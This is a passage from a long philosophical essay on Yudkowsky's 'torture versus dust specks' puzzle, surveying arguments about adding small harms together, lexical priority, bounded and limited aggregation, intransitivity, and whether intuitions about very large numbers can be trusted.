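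Suppose that 3^^^3 people each face this choice, and that the risk is a lottery with exactly one loser. If everyone reasons like Miller, they will all vote for the lottery. One of them will then suffer fifty years of torture, and the rest will avoid a speck. This is the same appeal to unanimity that supported the gamble with 500 lives, and it has the same limitation, because Yudkowsky didn't say that the victim was chosen by lot. If the victim is known in advance, that person loses almost everything and gets nothing from the arrangement.

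One commenter wrote that he would obviously risk torture himself to avoid a speck, but he still resisted the conclusion because in Yudkowsky's question someone is certain to be tortured. The distinction is a natural one, but it means objecting on the loser's behalf to a lottery that every participant wanted, including the loser.

Yudkowsky generalized the argument in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. People say that no amount of money is worth a life, yet they sneeze without calling a doctor, even though there is a minute chance that a doctor would save them. If preventing death had absolute priority over saving money or trouble, they would call every time. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with a similar point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm people or let them come to harm. If a robot gave this law strict priority, its behavior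 would never reflect the other two laws, because some tiny consideration of human safety would always decide what it did. Similarly, anyone who ranked the smallest risk of torture above any number of specks would never have a reason to care about specks.

A defender of specks might reply that torture outweighs any number of specks but a small enough risk of torture does not. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that this position is unstable because small risks accumulate. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of torture is better than a thousand specks. If someone makes that trade five million times, with independent risks, the chance that at least one person is tortured rises above 99%, while only 5 billion specks are avoided. A defender of specks who approves of each trade must then either accept near-certain torture to avoid a finite number of specks or deny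 that trades worth making separately are worth making together.

Another argument from the thread also relies on repetition, but less successfully. A commenter supposed that someone would face Yudkowsky's choice 10^17 times over fifty years. Choosing specks every time would put about 63 million specks a second into everybody's eyes and blind them all, which is plainly worse than torturing 10^17 people. But specks don't stay trivial when they accumulate in the same eye. In *Seq Rerun Torture vs Dust Specks*, a discussion from LessWrong's later rerun of the old posts, a reader mocked this kind of reasoning with chocolate. Giving a gram of it to each of 3^^^3 children who have never tasted any is a kindness, and it doesn't become a harm just because the children would all get diabetes if trillions of other people made the same choice. Recovering irrationalist's chain avoids most of this problem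 by spreading milder harms over more people instead of repeating them on the same people.

### Older versions of the puzzle

Philosophers had been arguing about the same conflict for more than a decade. In *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996), Larry Temkin described a range of pains from extreme torture to the mild discomfort of a hangnail. He thought that any pain in this range is better than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. Yet a hangnail throughout a very long life seems better than two years of excruciating torture. Temkin credited the idea to Stuart Rachels, who published his own version in *Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than* (1998). Both men took the conflict as evidence against transitivity, which Yudkowsky's argument assumes.

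Their main cases concern a single person who lives through all of the pain as it gets milder and longer, whereas nobody experiences more than one dust speck. Commenters who objected that the specks never add up to anything anyone feels had noticed a real difference between the two versions.

Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) is closer to Yudkowsky in both its case and its conclusion. Norcross asked whether it could be permissible to kill an innocent person to spare a vast number of people an hour of fairly minor headache. He argued that a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by how good their results are, should accept that it is permissible for some number of headaches. He also appealed to everyday risks. A lower national speed limit would save lives and somewhat inconvenience a great many drivers, but few people think a country is obliged to impose one. Yudkowsky's readers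 independently found similar examples of everyday risks, such as driving across town for $100.

T. M. Scanlon used a similar case to argue the other way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint compares with Jones's and the rescuers shouldn't add the viewers' complaints together.

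Yudkowsky mentioned none of these works in either post, and he changed the puzzle in two ways. Norcross could leave the number of headaches open because he needed to claim only that some number was enough. Yudkowsky fixed the number and made it so large that nobody who adds harms together can dispute that there are enough specks to equal a torture. This isolates the question of whether small harms add up without limit, but nobody can picture a number that large.

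He also changed what the reader's reaction was supposed to prove. Scanlon treated the conviction that Jones comes first as something a moral theory should explain, and Temkin and Rachels took such convictions seriously enough to doubt transitivity. Yudkowsky, writing on a blog about cognitive bias, treated the preference for specks as a symptom of bias. In "Circular Altruism", he added that people become indignant when asked to trade a "sacred" value, such as human life, for an ordinary one, such as money. As an illustration, he told a story, from memory and without a source, about a government agency that received a report recommending a cost-effective life-saving project. The agency rejected the report because nobody can put a dollar value on life, and it never carried out the project. Research on sacred values may explain why people recoil from the torture answer, but it can't show that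 they are mistaken, since people also recoil from things that are wrong.

When Hanson asked for a tally of readers' answers and expertise, Gowder suggested, with some exasperation, that one relevant field might be moral philosophy.

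## Reasons not to add small harms together

Many moral philosophers would choose the specks, and they disagree about why. In March 2026, Bentham's Bulldog gave the case for torture in a form short enough to show which premises they can deny:

- A mild pain is bad.
- Infinitely many mild pains are infinitely worse than one.
- A very intense pain is only finitely bad.
- So infinitely many mild pains are worse than one very intense pain.

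He uses infinity as shorthand and thinks a large enough finite number would be enough. Someone who prefers the specks can deny that a speck is bad at all, that more specks keep making things worse at the same rate, or that torture is bad in the same finite way. Other philosophers object to the idea of a total, or to the assumption that "worse than" puts outcomes in a single order.

### Specks that count for nothing

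Several of Yudkowsky's first commenters counted each dust speck as zero harm. The best reason for doing so is that someone who can hardly tell that anything has changed may not have been harmed, in which case there is nothing to multiply.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the standard reply. A thousand torturers each have one victim, wired to a machine. Each torturer turns his machine's switch a thousand times, and although the victim never notices the effect of a single turn, by the end he is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, so if unnoticeable effects count for nothing, none of the torturers does any harm.

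The same problem came up in the comments on the 2026 post. Bentham's Bulldog had imagined lowering people into 200-degree water, then into water a hundredth of a degree cooler, and so on down to a temperature that is merely uncomfortable. A commenter named Elif asked how one pain could be greater than another if the person couldn't feel the difference. But if no step makes the pain milder, the 200-degree water is no worse than the merely uncomfortable water.

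In Parfit's example, the small effects all reach the same victims, whereas each speck lands in a different person's eye. The example shows that an unnoticeable harm shouldn't be scored at zero, but it doesn't show that specks in different eyes add up. Yudkowsky's speck is also noticeable, though only barely. Scoring specks at zero would mean, oddly, that nobody has a reason to take even the slightest everyday risk to avoid one.

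### Torture in a class of its own

A more popular view is that specks are bad but no number of them is as bad as torture. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses a similar claim, that no number of mild headaches could outweigh an innocent person's life. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson considered that claim obviously true.

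People who reject adding small harms together often argue that agony differs in kind from irritation. Elif pointed out that a trillion radio waves can't knock an electron loose, though a single gamma ray can. Another critic, Avi Parrack, imagined repeatedly warming a thimble of water very slightly while adding many more molecules. Each step seems to leave more water in the thimble, but eventually the water boils away. Perhaps something fundamental also changes at some point along a chain of ever milder pains.

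That would block the spectrum argument at one of its steps. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky objects that this requires "an infinitely sharp moral gradient", where moving one atom a tiny distance could change the badness of an outcome from nothing to infinity. He also objects that, as with Asimov's robots, the lower tier would never affect a decision.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the comparison with boiling water by saying that water boils because a physical process starts at a certain temperature, and nothing like that happens to badness. He also argues against drawing a sharp line between two intensities of pain. His example starts with one person who feels a pain just above the line for ten minutes. Shortening the pain by a second and giving it to 100,000 times as many people is surely worse. After 599 such steps, a vast number of people feel the pain for one second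 each. Replacing each of those seconds with ten minutes of a pain just below the line also seems worse. So some number of people with the milder pain are worse off, taken together, than one person with the stronger pain, which the line was supposed to rule out. To keep the line, a defender must deny either that every step makes things worse or that ten minutes of a barely milder pain is worse than one second of the stronger one.

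Raph, another critic, proposed that the line lies where pain becomes unbearable, so that the sufferer would do anything to make it stop. That line may be vague, just as there is no exact number of hairs that makes a man bald. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it can be vague whether something is infinitely bad. He adds that the color of the light in a room might affect whether someone can bear a pain, and that a change of lighting surely can't matter more than the torture of a googolplex more people. Vagueness also doesn't remove the difficulty, because any precise definition of "unbearable" gives some tiny step enormous weight, even if nobody can say which step it is.

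Elif divided the pain of a hand in hot water into five levels, with boundaries at about 44, 47, 50 and 53 °C. Another commenter assumed that a minute at 53 °C marked the boundary between the top two levels, and asked whether Elif would let everyone on Earth endure that water for 59.9 seconds to remove a 1-in-10^100 chance that one person endures it for 60.1 seconds. Elif was "still thinking about it."

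Aaron Bergman, who also defends the view that some suffering can't be offset by anything, has drawn a curve on which badness rises smoothly and without limit as pain approaches a certain intensity. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that he was wrong to say the curve had to jump, but points out that there is still an intensity at which badness is finite and a very slightly higher one at which it is infinite.

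Yudkowsky's other objection, about the vanishing lower tier, is about risk. Smith first represents lexical priority in the simplest way, by making a death infinitely bad. A doctor must choose between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient. The risk of death is 20% for the first drug, 1% for the second and tiny for the third. A fraction of infinity is still infinite, so all three drugs count as equally bad, and the doctor may prescribe any of them.

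Following Chad Lee-Stronach, Smith gives each outcome two scores and compares the second scores only if the first are tied. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The three drugs now score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and very nearly (0, 0), so the doctor should choose the third.

This doesn't help someone who wants to drive to the pharmacy because a friend has a headache. If the drive has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone, its first score is slightly below zero, so staying home is better however many friends have headaches. Smith therefore considers letting people ignore risks below some threshold, such as one in 5 million. But suppose one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. Under the threshold, someone could give a friend a pill from the pile. If 10 million friends each received one, somebody would certainly die, although each gift was permissible.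 The problem is worse if the outcomes are listed by which pill the friend gets, because each then has a one-in-10-million chance and all of them are ignored.

Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be abnormal, but not ones that are merely improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive might be abnormal, while drawing the poisoned pill would be no more abnormal than drawing any other. He is trying to show only that decision theory can represent lexical priority, not that lexical priority is true. If he succeeds, headaches and specks can sometimes affect decisions, which answers Yudkowsky's second objection but not his first.

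### A total with a ceiling

Someone can avoid making torture infinitely bad by holding that each extra speck counts for less than the one before. Ibrahim Dagher defends a view of this kind, called bounded aggregation. Let the first speck have a badness of 1, and let each further speck be *r* times as bad as the last, where *r* is a little less than 1. The total for *n* specks is

*B*(*n*) = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1) = (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

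As *n* grows, *r*^*n* shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) but never reaches it. If *r* is one half, the totals run 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on, always below 2. If *r* is one billionth less than 1, the decline is much gentler and the limit is a billion. If one torture is a billion times as bad as the first speck, no finite number of specks can match it, not even 3^^^3.

The problem with a ceiling on total harm is that later victims count for less. Once 8 billion people, roughly everyone now alive, have specks, one more speck counts for about a three-thousandth as much as the first, though it feels the same to the person who gets it. Bentham's Bulldog objects that the badness of his headache can't depend on how many aliens in distant galaxies have headaches too. The argument for counting two lives as twice one life relied on the same principle, which is incompatible with a ceiling.

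The implications are worse if torture has a ceiling too. With the same *r*, after about 21 billion tortures, one more would be less bad than the first speck in a world without any. A defender could avoid this by putting ceilings only on mild pains, but would then have to say how intense a pain must be to have no ceiling, which brings back the sharp line. One reader defending the bounded view replied that later specks may be just as bad as the first, and that only the scale of overall value is nonlinear. This makes the view less insulting to later victims, but it still implies that there is less reason to spare them than earlier ones.

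A ceiling on how much small harms can add up to offers the most careful answer to the demand for a sharp break. Raph cited an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering that distinguishes two claims. The stronger claim is that a single instance of some pain is worse than any number of instances of a slightly milder pain. Someone who prefers the dust specks to the torture needs only the weaker claim, that some large number of instances of the worse pain is worse than any number of the milder ones.

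For example, a chain of pains could run from torture to specks, with each pain 0.1% milder than the one above it. The total badness of each pain would have a ceiling a billion times the badness of its first instance. Enough people in any pain on the chain would outweigh one person in the pain just above it. But the total for 10 billion people in the worse pain would be within 0.005% of its ceiling. That total is above the milder pain's ceiling, so no number of people in the milder pain could outweigh it. After about 21,000 steps, the ceiling is lower than the badness of one torture, so no number of people in a pain that mild could outweigh one person being tortured.

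Bentham's Bulldog accepts the distinction but doesn't think it helps much. Even with the distinction, the view still implies that replacing each of those 10 billion people with a billion others in almost exactly the same pain would not make things worse. He finds that very hard to believe, as will many people who prefer the specks, although it is a less dramatic claim than a jump to infinity.

The bounded view handles ordinary risk more easily than lexical priority does, because it treats torture as only finitely bad, so a small enough chance of torture is less bad than a speck. Some people also want a ceiling to stop tiny chances of enormous payoffs from dominating every decision. But a choice that is best for one person can be bad when everyone makes it. With the numbers above, a one-in-2-billion chance of torture is half as bad as a first speck, so someone deciding alone should take that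 chance to avoid the speck. If 100 billion people did the same, about 50 would be tortured to spare the group specks that together are less bad than one torture.

Dagher finds arguments from risk the most worrying, and puts the probability that harms simply add up at about 40%. He imagines not knowing who he will be in a world where a vast number of people each get a speck and one person is tortured, and he would rather have a slightly worse speck for certain. Bentham's Bulldog replies that, by this reasoning, it would be a mistake to scratch an itch if that raised one's chance of torture by one in a googolplex. Dagher's reaction fits lexical priority better than it fits his own view, because a ceiling on the badness of specks gives no reason to fear so small a chance of a finite harm.

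### Nobody suffers the total

Like some of Yudkowsky's first commenters, Elif objected that nobody feels the sum of the specks. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation for her own later health, but relief for one person doesn't compensate another for pain. If harms to different people can't be added together, the torture can only be compared with each person's single speck.

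John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) is the best-known argument against counting people. Suppose someone owns a drug that could save either one stranger, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. Most people think she should save the five. But if the one is David, whom she knows and likes, most people think she may save him. Taurek thought these judgments conflict. If she had promised the drug to the five by contract, her liking for David wouldn't release her from that duty. Since she seems free to save David without such a contract, he concluded that she had no duty to save the larger number in the first place.

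Taurek said he would toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five others. Sung (2022) argues in *Never Just Save the Few* that the coin toss was only a suggestion. Sung reasons that if a rescuer's liking for David, the one person on his side of the choice, is enough to defeat a duty to save the many, it is also enough to defeat a duty to give everyone an equal chance, so on Taurek's reasoning the rescuer may simply pick a group.

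Most people find this much harder to accept than torture for the sake of specks. Sung thinks that even someone almost persuaded by Taurek should save the five, because doing so is permissible if Taurek is right and may be required if he is wrong. She acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter for anyone who thinks there might be a duty to toss a coin. Her argument doesn't extend to the specks either, because some moral theories forbid choosing the torture and others forbid choosing the specks, and someone unsure about morality has to take both kinds seriously.

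The number of people harmed can matter even if nobody adds their harms together. Oxford University Press' *The moral mathematics of letting people die* describes a bystander on a pier with a single life raft. One stranger is drowning to the left and two to the right. The claim of the person on the left balances the claim of one person on the right. Nothing balances the other person's claim, so the bystander should push the raft to the right. This method gives no reason to prevent the dust specks instead of the torture, because one speck doesn't balance any part of a torture.

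A person can therefore respect the separateness of persons, save two lives over one and still refuse to torture anyone. But comparing people one at a time causes a problem when harms are close in size. A bystander who does this and always helps whoever has most at stake would have to spare one person fifty years of torture rather than spare a million people forty-nine years each.

Looking at one person at a time doesn't settle what to do about risk. Elif asked readers to choose, without knowing who they would be, between a world where one person in a trillion is tortured and a world where everyone gets a speck. Elif would never take the gamble on torture. Another commenter asked whether that would still be so if the torture were only a minute of excruciating pain, and estimated that people in rich countries run a far larger risk on the roads. About 8.6 in 100,000 of them died from road injuries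 in 2023. If even one such death in a thousand involves more than a minute of excruciating pain, the yearly risk is about 86,000 times the one Elif refused. When asked, Elif agreed that painless death would be better for people who face such risks, which by that estimate includes nearly everyone.

### Counting only comparable claims

Limited aggregation is the view that many serious harms can together outweigh a somewhat more serious one, but that no number of trivial harms can. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) gave the most discussed version, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. In this version, everyone with something at stake has a claim to be helped. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies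 the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, tests whether a claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one by imagining each person choosing between her own claim and a stranger's. People may show some partiality toward themselves. Someone with only enough money to prevent her own legs from being paralyzed or to save a stranger's life may keep the use of her legs, so her claim is relevant to a death. She may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache isn't relevant to a death. By the same test, a dust speck isn't relevant to torture.

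Suppose, as Voorhoeve does, that a thousand cases of paralysis outweigh one death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paralysis. Suppose also that a lost finger is relevant to paralysis but not to death. The rule then gives these verdicts:

| Options | Claims that count | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 1,000 cases of paralysis | All | The 1,000 |
| 1 death or a trillion headaches | The death | The 1 |
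| 1,000 cases of paralysis or a billion lost fingers | All | The billion |
| 1 death, 1,000 cases of paralysis or a billion lost fingers | The death and the paralysis | The 1,000 |

The first two verdicts are popular. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% thought both could, and 31% thought neither could. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in the question were probably overrepresented. He also cites the public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials setting priorities for Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, ranked tooth capping above treatment for fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective.

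The last two rows of the table illustrate the best-known objection. On this view, a rescuer who can help either the thousand or the billion should save the billion people's fingers. If she learns that she could also save someone from death, she should switch to the thousand, although she still won't save the dying person. Critics including Parfit and Norcross find this bizarre. She would even have a reason to spend time finding out whether she could save the dying person, despite knowing that she wouldn't save them.

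Voorhoeve answers with the case of a man who has a spare room. The man may decline to take in an asylum seeker because he prefers to live alone. If an old friend whose past favor he has promised to return also asks to stay, he may no longer choose to live alone, but he may turn the friend away to house the asylum seeker. The promise rules out living alone even if he doesn't keep it. Similarly, Voorhoeve thinks it would be disrespectful to let someone die to save other people's fingers, but not to prevent a thousand cases of paralysis.

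That is a reasonable answer when the dying person is a separate option. *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) describes cases that it doesn't cover. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or 10 facing a severe one, and under the rule they should go to the 100. On the way, they learn that the group of 100 also includes someone who is dying. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim anywhere, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The 10 severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew should turn around because they learned that someone in the first group is in even greater need.

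Comparing each claim only with those on the other side leads to a different problem. Suppose 10 people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person. Add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The single mild claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. That single claim can be enough to reverse the decision, so under this rule the rescuer should help the dying person and one person with a mild impairment instead of the billion and ten people on the other side. Philosophers still disagree about whether the rule can be repaired. Mann defends and extends it in *The relevance view*, a response to Tomlin, while Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that it requires cyclical choices and that Voorhoeve's attempt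 to deal with this fails.

### Prospects and outcomes

Voorhoeve limits his 2015 discussion to choices whose results are certain. Anyone who extends limited aggregation to risk has to decide how strong a person's claim is when she faces only a chance of harm. One can judge people's prospects (*ex ante*), so that a small chance of death gives only a weak claim, or judge outcomes (*ex post*) by how badly things will go for whoever turns out to be unlucky.

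A health service might have to choose between saving one patient from certain death and removing a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people, which would save ten lives on average. If the strength of a claim depends on the risk a person faces, each of the million has a claim that may be too weak to count against a death, so the patient comes first. Tomlin notes that the philosopher Michael Otsuka reasons in a similar way about low risks of death to many people and a certain, serious harm to one. The drawback is that a known victim takes priority over a larger number of victims who have not yet been identified. If the strength of a claim depends instead on what actually happens to a person, the roughly ten people who will die without the service's help have claims as strong as the patient's.

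But judging by outcomes makes everyday risks hard to justify. In a big enough country, letting people drive to the pharmacy for headache pills will almost certainly kill someone, and no number of headaches is relevant next to that person's claim. Voorhoeve uses similar reasoning to defend spending public money on minor illnesses. In a large population, a few untreated colds will turn into life-threatening lung infections, and the strong claims of the people who would get them can justify treating colds.

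Judging by each person's prospects and judging by outcomes give opposite answers to the lottery version of Yudkowsky's puzzle, in which one loser is tortured and everyone else avoids a speck. Judging by prospects favors the lottery, because each person has a stronger claim against the speck than against so small a chance of torture. If outcomes are what matter, it is better to give everyone a speck, because the lottery is certain to get someone tortured and a speck is too minor to count against that. People who simply add harms together never face this conflict, because the sum of everyone's expected harm equals the expected total.

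Raph objected that arguments from risk concern how to make decisions and can't show which outcomes are worse. Bentham's Bulldog replied by comparing the gambles themselves, adapting an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. His example has *N* distant galaxies, where *N* is enormous. In each, either everyone on a planet stubs a toe or one person runs a 1-in-*N* risk of torture. If the risk is better in every galaxy, and nothing in one galaxy affects another, then taking the risk in all of them seems better overall. He says someone would then almost certainly be tortured. If the risks are independent, the probability is about 63%, though adding galaxies with the same risk would bring it arbitrarily close to certainty. Someone who judges by outcomes can still reject the argument by denying that what is better in each galaxy must be better overall.

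### Giving up transitivity

Limited aggregation can lead to cyclical choices, because neighboring pains on a spectrum are relevant to each other but the pains at the two ends aren't. Tomlin doesn't find this very troubling in choices about whom to help, since even a utilitarian's choices can be cyclical. Suppose a prize can go to A, B, or C, and the public prefers them in that order. If C would be miserable about losing to A in particular, a utilitarian may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

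Temkin and Rachels make the bolder claim that "better than" can be cyclic, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), as Tomlin describes it, Temkin argues that how we should compare two sets of harms depends on how the harms are related. When one harm is only slightly milder than another, the number of people harmed can determine which is worse, but virtually no number of minor nosebleeds would be worse than fifty people with quadriplegia. If different comparisons call for different standards, there is no reason to expect the results to form a single ranking. Someone who thinks this can accept every step of the spectrum argument and still prefer the specks.

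The usual objection to circular preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that the person prefers at each step but that leaves her with what she started with and less money. She can escape it by refusing the last trade because of the trades she has already made, or by refusing an earlier one because she sees where it leads. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to believe that the merits of swapping A for C depend on how she came to have A. But the money pump argument is about what a person should prefer or do, so Temkin could accept that she should refuse a trade and still insist that the trade would lead to a better outcome.

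Another of Bentham's Bulldog's arguments is about value directly. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Having both A and B can then be compared with having both B and C in two ways. Matching A with B, and B with C, makes the first pair better on both counts. Matching B with itself, and A with C, makes the second pair better. So anyone who gives up transitivity must also give up the principle that a combination with better parts is better overall, at least when the parts don't affect each other. Temkin's defenders can reply that if comparisons depend on what is being compared, matching the parts one by one is not a reliable test.

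Circular rankings also make it harder to decide under risk. Calculating expected value requires a number for how good each outcome is, and no set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. People who accept such rankings would need another way to compare gambles, including the small ones they take every day.

The philosopher Theron Pummer argues that giving up transitivity doesn't even remove the sharp break. He compares each pain on the spectrum directly with the original torture. Enough people suffering a slightly milder torture would be worse than one person suffering the original, but no number of specks would be. So somewhere on the spectrum there are two almost identical pains, only one of which could outweigh the torture if enough people suffered it.

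## Whether intuitions about large numbers can be trusted

The theories that favor the specks, from those that put a ceiling on the total badness of minor harms to those that allow circular rankings, are all attempts to make sense of the conviction that no number of specks could be as bad as fifty years of torture. Yudkowsky attributed this conviction to scope insensitivity, and if he was right, the theories are based on a mistake.

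His diagnosis is a debunking argument, one that discredits a belief by explaining what caused it. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence about the weather, even on a day when it happens to be right. Applied to the specks, the argument is roughly this:

1. People can't picture 3^^^3 victims, or feel any differently about them than about a million.
2. Their conviction that specks never outweigh torture comes from what they picture and feel.
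3. So they would have the conviction even if 3^^^3 specks were far worse than the torture.
4. A conviction that people would have whether or not it was true is no evidence that it is true.

Distrusting intuitions about large numbers removes a reason to choose the specks, but it doesn't provide a reason to choose the torture. Stocco (2022) concedes this about a similar argument in *The repugnant conclusion is not a problem for the total view*. Hanson, who found the torture answer obvious, couldn't picture 3^^^3 people either. Anyone who defends that answer needs an argument that doesn't depend on how the two outcomes feel, such as the chain of small steps from torture to specks.

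Few people dispute the first premise, which *Scope Insensitivity* states as a fact about the human brain. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third premises.

### Broome's bridges and Huemer's folded paper

Philosophers developed the argument mainly to address another puzzle, the repugnant conclusion, which Parfit named in 1984. This is the claim that for any large population of very happy people, there could be a better and much bigger one in which every life is barely worth living. It follows from the view that one outcome is better than another whenever it contains more total well-being. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) calls it the most prominent objection to that view.

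In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the British philosopher John Broome writes that "we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers". He compares such intuitions to a builder's feel for materials, which is good enough for laying a log across a stream but not for spanning a broad river, which requires engineering. In his view, questions about billions of people similarly require theory.

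Unlike engineering theories, which can be checked against bridges that stand or fall, a theory of how harms add up has to start from judgments about small cases, and these can't tell the main rivals apart. On one view, each dust speck counts for a billionth less than the one before, so the total badness has a ceiling. A thousand specks then add up to 999.9995 times the badness of the first. Nobody's intuition could distinguish that from the 1,000 given by simple addition, yet the two views give opposite answers about 3^^^3 specks.

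Broome's explanation also depends on the numbers being large. Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, suggests that it may not work for versions of the puzzle with fewer people. In one experiment, most participants preferred one person at level 5 on a five-point happiness scale to 15 people at level 1, and 15 people are easy to picture. But the result is hard to interpret because, as Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Population ethical intuitions*, the scale labeled level 1 "very sad", so participants may have thought those 15 lives were worse than not existing.

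Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) compares a world of one million very happy people with a world of 100 million whose lives are only slightly good. Huemer argues that our feelings about the two worlds depend heavily on how well the average person is doing but, beyond a fairly low number, hardly at all on how many people there are. Similarly, the promise of a billion years of some pleasure would excite us little more than the promise of a million. Since the larger world's great advantage is its size, our feelings would count against it whether or not size matters.

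People are also bad at compounding small amounts. Huemer imagines folding a sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. He thinks people make an extreme version of this mistake when they say that no amount of headache relief could be worth a life. But the dispute is over whether headaches add up the way layers of paper do.

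Besides bias, Huemer considers whether an intuition conflicts with other firm intuitions, whether independent arguments count against it, whether it has any support beyond itself, and whether the opposite view has a natural explanation. The preference for specks does badly on most of these tests. It conflicts with the steps of the spectrum argument, the arguments from everyday risk count against it independently, and simple addition would explain why the torture is better. Ideas such as the separateness of persons do give it some support beyond the intuition itself.

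If a failure of imagination makes people neglect totals, careful thought might correct it. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 people and found that participants cared about both the average and the total welfare of a population. Participants judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. When prompted to reflect, they leaned more toward the population with the better total. This fits Huemer's account, although people may also take a request to think carefully as a hint to do arithmetic.

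### Hangnails and two years of torture

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can picture huge numbers, and asks what people would think if they could. Pummer compares one person's two years of excruciating torture with many mildly annoying hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person. About 525,000 of these pains add up to a year of pain.

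Pummer asks whether the torture is worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, then 8, and so on, doubling up to 128 years. People can imagine these amounts by picturing, say, 128 people with a year of pain each. Dividing the same pain among more people, so that each has only a minute of it, surely wouldn't make it worse. Many people are as confident that the torture is worse than 128 years of hangnail pain as they are that it is worse than 4. Pummer argues that if some larger amount would change their minds, they should become less confident as they approach it. Since they don't, they would probably still think the torture was worse if they could picture any number of hangnail pains. He concludes that people who share the intuition have some reason to trust it, but he doesn't say how strong that reason is compared with the opposing arguments.

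How much doubt to expect depends on how far off the larger amount is. Pummer says it might seem that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. At that rate, about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years of them, would be worse than two years of torture. His 128 years are about a ten-thousandth of that. He thinks people can arguably picture a crowded football stadium, but 50,000 spectators with a year of pain each would add up to only 4% of the 1.2 million years. Someone who would change her mind at the full amount might therefore feel no doubt at these smaller ones.

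People might also give the same answer for every amount because their intuitions don't track quantity reliably. The Georgia shoppers' offers hardly changed with the number of birds, but it would be a mistake to conclude that more dead birds are never worse. Pummer's readers, however, see all the amounts together, and people usually respond to quantity when they can compare.

The exchange rate of 10,000 hangnail pains per second of torture suggests an argument for the other side. Someone who accepts it for one second could go on to accept 20,000 pains for two seconds, and so on up to two years. Pummer replies that many people stop agreeing once the torture lasts hours or even minutes, well before the numbers get too big to imagine. An hour of torture at this rate equals about 68 years of hangnail pain, which is within the range he has already asked about.

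Huemer draws the opposite lesson from a similar shift. Some people think no amount of mild pleasure could be as good as fifty years of ecstasy, yet a thousand years of it seem better than one second of ecstasy. Huemer infers that people reject the trade for fifty years only because they can't grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last. That explanation works less well for torture if people's doubts begin while the numbers are still small enough to grasp. Perhaps an hour of torture involves terror and helplessness that a second doesn't, which would support Gowder's doubts about very brief torture.

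According to Jacobsson, Gustafsson (the philosopher who defends money-pump arguments) thinks intuition fails because of extreme trade-offs rather than large numbers as such. For example, a small error about each person could grow with the number of people. Someone who mistakes a life worth 1 unit for a life worth nothing will undervalue a thousand such lives by 1,000 units. This explanation also covers versions of the repugnant conclusion with smaller numbers. But Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson needs to explain why people's judgments are so systematic. Random errors would lead some people to overrate the slightly good lives and others to underrate them.

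### Specks and broken fingers

Surveys like the one about birds compare larger and smaller amounts of the same harm. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, doubts that they can discredit a comparison between very different harms. He imagines someone who thinks that ugly art is bad but that no amount of it could be as bad as extreme suffering. It would be odd to tell her that she had underestimated how much ugly art there might be, because she thinks the two harms differ in kind. Someone who prefers the dust specks to the torture may think the same about irritation and agony. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers the surveys, people's declining sensitivity to each additional death, and the brain's limited sense of number, and finds no convincing case in them against intuitions about large numbers.

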